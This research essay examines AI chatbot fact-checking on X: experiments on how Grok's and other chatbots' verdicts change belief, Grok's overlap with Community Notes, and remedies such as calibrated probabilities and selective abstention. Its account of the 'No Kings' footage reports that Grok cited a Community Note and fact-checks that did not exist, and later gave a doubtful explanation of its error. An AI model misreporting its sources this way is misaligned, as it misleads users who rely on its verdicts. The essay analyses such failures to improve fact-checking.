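A wrong verdict does harm only if people believe it or repeat it. Experiments suggest that people believe AI fact-checks. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. For scale, Coppock et al. (2023) found that fact-checks around the 2020 US election reduced false beliefs by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. About two-thirds of that effect remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks.

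### Wrong verdicts persuade too

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies in which 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, then rated that headline again. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search and began every answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news sites and the other on right-leaning ones. Participants in the first study used both, while those in the second chose one.

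| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A false alarm lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrongly endorsing a false headline raised trust in it less than half as much in the first study and about a quarter as much in the second. Participants had trusted the false headlines less to begin with, so a lack of room for ratings to rise can't explain the difference. For each reader, a false alarm may therefore be the more damaging mistake.

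The rows for wrong verdicts are based on less data, because the chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. Some of the change in ratings may come from people feeling they should respond to the answer they had just read. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between.

Taken at face value, the first study's figures imply that a chatbot that correctly confirms 90% of true headlines and calls the rest false would raise trust in true headlines by 0.74 points on average (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). If it were right only 68% of the time, a rough estimate for Grok's public replies, the gain would fall to 0.33 points. Below about 51%, it would lower trust in true headlines on average. People might learn to trust a chatbot less if it was wrong that often, but only if they found out about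 the errors.

### Why an older chatbot didn't help

Earlier results were worse. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 Americans, using 40 headlines, half of them true. It measured the gap between the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines that participants believed. Fact-checks by people widened this gap by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

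ChatGPT rejected most of the false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, but ChatGPT gave people little reason to believe those headlines. Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by nearly 13 points. The chatbots built by He and colleagues confirmed most true headlines, which probably explains much of the improvement.

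The two experiments found opposite effects for uncertain answers. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, whereas an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both of the later studies. The difference may be due to wording. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible before saying it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support. "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning, and in one of the two studies it also reduced trust in true headlines. An AI that abstains can therefore still make readers' beliefs less accurate.

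### Party loyalty and named chatbots

When participants in the experiment by Renault and colleagues knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity users.

He and colleagues found that politics mattered much less. Participants mostly recognised which way each chatbot leaned, yet corrections of false headlines worked about equally well regardless of the lean. The one clear effect was that true headlines that were politically unwelcome to a participant gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be from the other side.

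Reputation could explain the difference, because the experimental chatbots had no history and Grok has a famous owner. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports this explanation. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which persuaded participants less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. When someone tags Grok to win an argument, its verdict may therefore convince them more than it convinces their opponent.

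### Reliance on confident wording in four languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how bilingual people respond to a chatbot's wording. Participants saw a hard geography question and the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. In a separate test on exam questions, the researchers measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

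| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a confident answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| A confident answer is wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both happen | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two, calculated from unrounded figures. It doesn't prove that people rely on chatbots too much, since GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time and looking things up takes effort. But the same reliance becomes riskier on harder questions. If half of a chatbot's confident verdicts on disputed videos were wrong, English speakers who still relied on 66% of them would accept a wrong verdict a third of the time.

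More hedging wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and at most 4% of its English ones. Yet the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt. Chatbot wording calibrated for English readers could therefore still mislead Japanese readers.

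### How many people see Grok's replies

Most of Grok's verdicts reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. About 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something. In the sample, 77% of users appeared only once.

Replies with small audiences can still get many views in total. If half of all replies get at least 44 views each, a million replies get at least 22 million views. A screenshot of a reply can also reach far more people than the reply itself.

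Grok and Community Notes mostly cover different posts. Only 4.9% of the posts that users asked Grok about received any note, displayed or not. Wack and Warren found 15.6% in early 2026, but they counted only requests for fact-checks. Among posts that prompted such requests in the earlier sample, 10% received a note, which accounts for about half of the gap. X began allowing AI note writers between the two studies, which may explain some of the rest.

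When both systems cover a post, Grok usually responds first. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post, and that in 86% of cases someone had asked Grok before a helpful note became visible. By early 2026, Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Grok's verdict is therefore often the only one available while a post is spreading fastest.

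### How an error can travel in a circle

Bobek and colleagues found that in spring 2025, posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to receive a helpful note, after adjusting for popularity and other differences. They suggested using such questions to identify posts that need checking. X now uses them when it selects posts for AI note writers.

Those writers and Grok can both search X for evidence. CJR describes Grok as generating responses from what X's users post. Some contributors also cite Grok's replies in their notes. A mistaken reply can therefore become evidence for a note, and Grok can later find the note and treat it as confirmation. The error can also start in a note. Wack and Warren found that the first note came before the first question to Grok on 45.5% of the posts that had both.

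Errors could also spread through training, though more slowly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recalls the leaders of Community Notes saying that its signal is very useful for training Grok. Tang's account is second-hand and concerns wording that appeals to both political sides, so it doesn't show that errors in notes have entered Grok's training.

Copying matters because people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a video is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and two checkers are each right 80% of the time. If they work independently and both say "fake", the odds that it is fake are 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or 94%. If the second checker copies the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

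Partial copying gives a result in between. If the second checker copies a share *s* of its verdicts, it agrees with a correct first verdict with probability *s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) and with a wrong one with probability *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strongly its agreement supports the first verdict.

| Share of verdicts the second checker copies | Value of its agreement (ratio) | Chance that the video is fake |
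|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 94% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 81% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 80% |

When a note and a Grok reply agree, readers rarely know which row applies. If they assume the two checkers are independent when the second always copies the first, they will be 94% confident in verdicts that are right 80% of the time, even if each checker's stated confidence is accurate.

### The "No Kings" footage

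MSNBC's Boston protest video showed a huge crowd on Boston Common at a "No Kings" rally against President Trump in October 2025. An AI-written note, which CJR attributes to Zesty Walnut Grackle, misdated the video to 2017. Grok's replies, and posts by people who trusted them, spread the error further. Accounts of the episode give a partial timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 18, about 11:35 am | MSNBC airs the aerial footage |
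| Probably October 18 | An AI writer proposes a note dating the video to 2017 |
| Soon after the broadcast, exact time unclear | Grok starts telling users that the video is from 2017 |
| October 19 | Influencers and Senator Ted Cruz repeat the claim |
| October 20 | The BBC publishes a correction, and MSNBC confirms the date |
| By October 21 | Cruz's post is no longer available |

PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to establish the time of the broadcast. It also found that four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire had shown similar views that day. In *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, Thompson (2025) compared landmarks and showed that a 2017 protest had taken place in a different part of the park.

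The note was probably written on the day of the rally, because it contrasted the video with "today's No Kings rally". It gave the wrong year without hedging and linked to three web pages, none of which showed that the footage was old.

The screenshots showed that the note's status was still "Needs ratings", but people who shared them made the claim sound more authoritative. One X account posted the screenshot with the claim that "Analysts are calling this the biggest FRAUD in American history," although the only known analyst was the bot that wrote the unapproved note.

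Whether Grok relied on the note is less certain. *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* (Cole, 2025) reports BBC Verify's conclusion that Grok's claim "appears to have been sourced" from the note. PolitiFact also reports that some of Grok's replies repeated the note's claim, but it too cites the BBC, so the agreement between these accounts adds little to the BBC's finding.

ThatsNonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) reports that Grok's replies referred to a Community Note and to "multiple fact-checks", which did not exist. The article's details deserve some caution because it names a different 2017 protest from the other accounts. Grok later gave another explanation, quoted by Cole, that attributed the error to superficial similarities to archived footage. That explanation may not be reliable, and both explanations could be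 true of different replies.

The note probably influenced at least some of Grok's answers. The published accounts don't establish whether Grok had already made the mistake before the note was written, or where the note's author got the year 2017. The author could have misjudged the footage independently, or copied someone's post or even an early Grok reply. X's public data include the time each note was written, so researchers could check whether Grok's first wrong reply came earlier. If it did, the note can't have been the original source of Grok's error.

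The corrections were uneven. Cole writes that Grok retracted the claim within hours, while ThatsNonsense reports that Grok gave the right date two days after its incorrect responses. Since Grok writes a new answer for each user, correct and incorrect replies may have overlapped. Zesty Walnut Grackle's correction included a screenshot of its mistaken note. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) records a contributor approving a different note on October 19, which linked to similar footage from the day of the rally. The record doesn't show which post that note was on.

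These corrections didn't reach everyone who had seen the claim. Grok's corrected replies were on X, but the claim had also spread on Facebook. Suzanne Downing, a conservative commentator in Alaska, had repeated it in a Facebook video on the morning of October 19, crediting "awesome people on X". By Monday morning, people had shared her video more than 700 times, and Cole reports that she never retracted it.

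Recordings of the same crowd from the same day, made independently of the note and the replies that repeated it, settled the matter. CNN's similar footage came from one of the Boston stations, so it wasn't a separate recording. But a single reliable recording from October 18 was better evidence than any number of those replies.

### Whether Grok displaces human contributors

People who can ask Grok may have less reason to request or write a Community Note. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project what participation in Community Notes would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell by statistically significant amounts.

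Three months is a short baseline, and this one included a presidential inauguration, when users may have had more to dispute than usual. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok arrived, but they say their data don't show that Grok caused it. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes.

Some of the decline began earlier. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, ten months before Grok's launch. New contributors have also become less likely to stay, with 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

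To test whether people stop writing notes because so few are displayed, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes just missed it. Getting a note published had no clear effect on whether they wrote another. This is some reason to doubt that AI writers drive people away by taking over the displayed notes, though competition could discourage them in other ways.

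Evidence from other sites also suggests that chatbots don't always replace human help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts in Reddit communities for factual questions rose by 5% relative to comparison communities. The increase could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Whether chatbots replace human help seems to depend on the community, and neither site closely resembles a system for correcting other people's posts.

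If Grok does reduce human participation, it may lose some of the evidence that improves its answers, such as the note it cited on the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. X could measure the effect on participation by hiding Grok from a random sample of users for a few months and counting how many notes they requested, wrote and rated.

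## Ways to reward calibrated fact-checking

Accounts on X overclaim because views don't depend on accuracy. Community Notes hides confirmations because of a rule in its code, and chatbots guess partly because most tests don't penalise wrong answers. Each fault needs a different remedy. Researchers have tested some remedies in experiments, but others are still supported mostly by arithmetic.

### Public track records

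A reader of one confident post can't see how the account's last 50 claims turned out. A platform could show that record beside the account's name on every post, as a Brier score or in plain words such as "claims 95% certainty, right 70% of the time". The review by Evans and colleagues suggests that a visible record would help. It would have to be hard to miss, because the buyers in Moore's experiment still favoured confidence when they had to remember past errors themselves.

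A track record would also take a long time to build. Suppose two accounts judge the same videos and are both right 70% of the time, but one always states 95% confidence and the other 70%. The overconfident account's Brier score is worse by 0.0625 on average, but on a single video it is better by 0.0875 if both are right and worse by 0.4125 if both are wrong. Because of this variation, the average gap reaches twice its standard error (a common minimum for calling a difference real) only after about 54 settled videos. An account that made one such claim a week would need about a year, and its owner could abandon a bad record by opening a new account.

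Accounts could also improve their scores by debunking obvious jokes, unless the platform compared them only on claims they had all judged. A post that merely asks whether Netanyahu is "no more" states no probability, so it can't be scored. If unscored posts carried no penalty, a scoring system would encourage people to insinuate claims instead of stating them with false certainty.

### Trust and distrust buttons

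A platform can change its social rewards without settling any disputes. Globig, Holtz and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 951 participants on simulated platforms (*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, 2023). They added "trust" and "distrust" buttons, arguing that people can like a post for many reasons but trust it only if they think it is true.

In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 100 posts from PolitiFact, half of them true. They pressed "trust" more often on true posts than false ones, by 9.9 percentage points, and "distrust" more often on false posts than true ones, by 15.6 points. The gaps for "like" and "dislike" were only 6.0 and 3.4 points.

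New participants then chose which posts to share and saw how others reacted. They believed the reactions were live, but the researchers had taken them from the first experiment. In the third experiment, 391 people saw 20 true and 20 false posts. The overall sharing rates and the gaps between true and false posts imply these figures.

| Feedback participants saw | True posts shared | False posts shared | True posts as a share of all shared |
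|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 25.5% | 50.8% |
| Likes and dislikes | 32.5% | 28.3% | 53.5% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 41.3% | 31.2% | 57.0% |

The mix of true and false posts improved, but participants who saw trusts and distrusts also shared more false posts than the other groups, because they shared more of both kinds. Globig and colleagues describe the overall result as a reduction in the sharing of misinformation, which fits their second experiment better. In that experiment, people who saw only trusts shared about 22% of the false posts, compared with 29% for people who saw only likes and about 24% for people who saw no feedback. Most of the difference between trusts and likes therefore came from likes increasing the sharing of false posts.

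The participants had no followers to keep, no revenue and no cause to promote. On a real platform, an organised group could press "distrust" on accurate posts, as Telegram users apparently did with the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The buttons also reward what readers believe, so anyone who took the shadow on Netanyahu's hand for a sixth finger would have trusted the post that pointed it out. The design doesn't distinguish "fake" from "probably fake", so it gives authors a reason to be right but not to state how sure they are.

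### Confirmations and better-sourced notes

X could change one setting in each of its two display rules so that readers see notes confirming accurate posts. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether showing these notes would strengthen belief in accurate claims without also lending credibility to posts that are misleading in context.

Such a test should come before any general release, because about half of the verifying notes on posts with a clear Grok verdict were on posts Grok judged false, and raters approved of those notes at least as readily as the rest. X could first check whether bridging would reject those notes by scoring the existing verifying notes under the display rules and having fact-checkers audit the ones that pass, without showing any to readers.

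Raters also approve notes whose sources don't support them. Wu and colleagues, who audited health notes, propose checking first whether a note's sources are relevant, then whether the note represents them correctly, and only then whether it is helpful. About a quarter of the notes that the crowd had rated Helpful failed on their sources, but fewer than 3% of the rest failed on helpfulness, which suggests that the crowd most needs help with sources.

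Hiding every note that failed would remove many accurate but badly sourced ones. Returning failed notes to their writers with a request for a better link would lose fewer of these. An AI could also find the evidence. When OpenAI's o3 searched for its own sources and wrote notes on the same posts, 92.1% passed all three checks, compared with 73.2% of the human notes. AI models did the checking and may favour writing like their own, but three human annotators also preferred o3's notes to the human ones in 87% of comparisons.

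### Training models to state honest probabilities

Developers could reward a model with a proper scoring rule instead of users' ratings, so that honest probabilities score best. The Brier score would work for claims that are either true or false.

On open questions, such as where someone took a photograph, a model rewarded only by the Brier score could answer "Atlantis" with 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. Adding one point for a right answer removes this loophole. If the model is right with probability *q* and states *p*, its expected reward is *q* − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model does best by stating *p* = *q*, and it also gains by choosing answers more likely to be right. At *q* = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model states 80% confidence and 0.60 if it states 100%.

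Correcting a model's confidence scores afterwards, using questions with known answers, takes less work than retraining it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) compares ways of doing this on six models, all now old. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, a method called Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 4.6 to 1.3 points. Platt scaling brings the model's average confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but it adjusts every score by the same formula, so the answers stay in the same order of confidence. The adjusted scores are therefore no better than the originals for separating right answers from wrong ones.

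Abbasli and colleagues split replies into single claims and gave each a confidence score, so that readers could see which claims to doubt. With GPT-4o, this method had a calibration error of only 0.6 points on trivia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the error was 41.2 points, because the model confidently stated claims that followed from the misconception. Having another model cross-examine the answers reduced the error to 11.2 points. Viral exposés resemble popular misconceptions more than trivia, so confidence scores that work well on ordinary questions could fail on disputed posts.

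### Answering only when confident enough

In selective fact-checking, a model gives a verdict only if its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model receives 1,000 claims and is 95% confident on 400 of them, 80% on 300, 65% on 200 and 55% on 100.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Error rate | Right verdicts lost per extra error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
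| None | 1,000 | 195 | 19.5% | – |
| 60% | 900 | 150 | 16.7% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 700 | 80 | 11.4% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 4.0 |

Each increase in the threshold gives up more right verdicts per error avoided than the one before. Moving from 75% to 90% avoids 60 errors but gives up 240 right verdicts, which is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers on tests reflect the same trade-off, and stating the penalty in advance lets the model use the matching threshold.

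The gain depends entirely on the model being less confident about claims it is likely to get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, answering only 400 claims would leave the error rate at 19.5%.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 300 real claims, each with evidence collected by human annotators and some unrelated passages. The models could answer that there wasn't enough information. The last two columns below show each model's score when a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses one or three points, and declining earns nothing.

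| Model | Verdicts given | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 153 | 50 | 103 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five answers | 212 | 163 | 49 | 114 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 118 | 28 | 90 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 121 | 38 | 83 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 57 | 22 | 35 | −9 |

The larger Qwen model gave fewer right verdicts than the smaller one, but it scores higher when the scoring rule deducts more than about 1.6 points per error. A developer who counted only right verdicts would pick the smaller model. Frequent abstention does not guarantee reliable verdicts, since Nemotron gave the fewest verdicts and had the lowest accuracy on them (72%). Asking the smaller Qwen model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, produced ten more right verdicts and one fewer error but took five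 times as much computation.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The systems they tested this way still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some may have learned the answers in training, but a user would have had no evidence to check.

### Two selective systems in practice

Yang's selective version of GPT-5.4 can search the web and academic papers and run code. The model decides when to answer "uncertain", with no fixed threshold. Yang compares it with three versions of the same model that had to give a verdict on all 95 claims.

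| Version | Right verdicts, of 95 | Undecided | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 92 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.0310 |
| No search, step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.0323 |
| Web search | 93 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0213 |
| Several tools, may abstain | 87 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.0385 |

The selective version looks worst partly because of how the study scores abstention. The study treats "uncertain" as a probability of 50%, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Six such answers add about 0.016 to the average, nearly the whole gap between the last two rows. If the model had thought one of these claims 80% likely to be true, stating that would have brought a penalty of only 0.16 on average. Under a proper scoring rule, a model can always do at least as well by giving its honest probability as by abstaining.

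Yang sees the six abstentions as caution about weak evidence, because five of them were on claims that relied on web pages, news or forums. But most of the other claims relied on such sources too, so the pattern doesn't show that source quality prompted the abstentions.

In Wang and colleagues' method, how much the model searches depends on its certainty about its verdict and the consistency of its explanations. If both are high, the model answers from memory. If only one is high, it runs a targeted search, and if both are low, it searches repeatedly.

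The researchers compared this with four other fact-checking systems. The closest, FIRE, searches when the model's stated confidence is low. On false claims that combined several facts, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.76 with the new method and 0.66 with FIRE. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score on false claims in a general-knowledge test rose from 0.23 to 0.66. But Mistral 7B's score on false scientific claims fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

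Targeted search helped most clearly when the model was certain but its explanations conflicted. On scientific claims, searching for the specific point of conflict scored 0.66, compared with 0.58 for a general search.

The improvement in calibration is harder to interpret. The certainty score is usually the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts, so a model that gives "true" a probability of 75% and "false" 25% scores only 0.5, even though it should be right three times in four. Some of the drop in calibration error may therefore come from the formula producing lower scores, rather than from the method being better at identifying wrong verdicts. Comparing the method with scaled-down stated confidence would show whether it does. The method also requires several answers per claim and access to the model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot often don't have.

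### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Honest probabilities are of little use if readers ignore them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two source documents. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 62.6% of the time when the certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below.

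People therefore respond to the stated certainty, which makes a miscalibrated figure dangerous. Half of the low-certainty verdicts in the experiment were correct, so the low percentages probably steered participants away from some correct answers. The percentages were also confusing. One verdict read "False" with 31% certainty, which sounds as if the claim was more likely true than false. But the researchers had calculated the figure from the spread of the model's probabilities, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. A phrase such as "85% likely to be fake" would avoid the ambiguity.

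Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words did not change how often participants used its verdicts, and some found the explanations contradictory. Participants relied most on the source documents, which they reported using in 67.8% of decisions, compared with 31.0% for the certainty percentage.

Vague hedges can cause misunderstandings. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI reply with hedged, neutral or confident wording. Detailed replies in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. In 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, more often when the reply was hedged. Misreading explained over a third of these cases, since the figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken. The hedged replies used phrases such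 as "I'm not sure" rather than probabilities, so the problem may be unclear wording more than uncertainty itself.

Sources seem to lose little trust when they express uncertainty numerically. In a survey experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that giving COVID-19 statistics as a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested news-style texts on contested topics such as immigration, including on the BBC News website. People's prior beliefs affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

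Stating uncertainty may even help a source keep people's trust when it later has to correct itself. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative fell less when the original message had acknowledged uncertainty.

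None of this stops people from exploiting a hedge. A politician caught on a genuine recording could quote only the 5% of doubt in "95% likely to be genuine". A flat verdict of "genuine" would prevent this, but if fact-checkers gave it to every recording they were 95% sure of, about one in 20 of those verdicts would be wrong. The errors would eventually embarrass the fact-checkers, and anyone denying a recording later could cite them.

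### Breaking news

Abstention is least useful in the first hours after a post appears, when people most want an answer. Wack and Warren found that of the posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% did so before a user first asked Grok about the post. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that first question. If the chatbot declines to answer during those hours, readers may be left with only the exposé.

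A calibrated probability doesn't help readers much if it only repeats the estimate they started with. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, the median respondent guessed that Grok rates 45% to 54% of the claims it checks as true, close to the 51.4% of posts it judged true. Telling such a reader that a new video has a 50% chance of being real gives them no new information.

The chatbot can still report what it has found, for example that no earlier copy of the video turned up and no second camera seems to have recorded the event. Grok often leaves this out. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The readers studied by Warren and colleagues relied most on evidence, so naming that evidence would probably help even when the chatbot can't yet give a verdict.

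### Disputes that never get settled

Every scoring system needs someone to decide what was true, but many disputes are never settled. In the toy model of engagement, an account that was wrong 40% of the time had to lose 75 extra units per confident error before hedging became the better strategy. If fact-checkers settle only 40% of disputes, the extra loss on each settled error has to rise to 187.5 units. Accounts would also learn to specialise in claims nobody can settle.

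Mistaken referees distort the incentive too. Suppose the referee's verdict is wrong in a random 10% of cases. An account that is 95% likely to be right will match the verdict only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so it scores best by stating 86% confidence. Random errors therefore reward underconfidence. If the referee's errors follow popular opinion, an account does best by predicting popular opinion, which would bring back the problem the score was meant to solve.

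Some claims have no simple answer even when evidence is available. The 300 claims used by Pavlíček and colleagues included 45 for which annotators had judged the evidence conflicting or selective, and no system identified more than seven of them. Scoring that allows only true or false would force a misleading answer on such claims.

Platforms could limit scoring to narrower questions that evidence can settle. For example, broadcast records and landmarks can establish whether a video of a protest is from 2017 or 2025. An account's record could leave out claims about what the size of the crowd means for the president's popularity, since that question has no definite answer.
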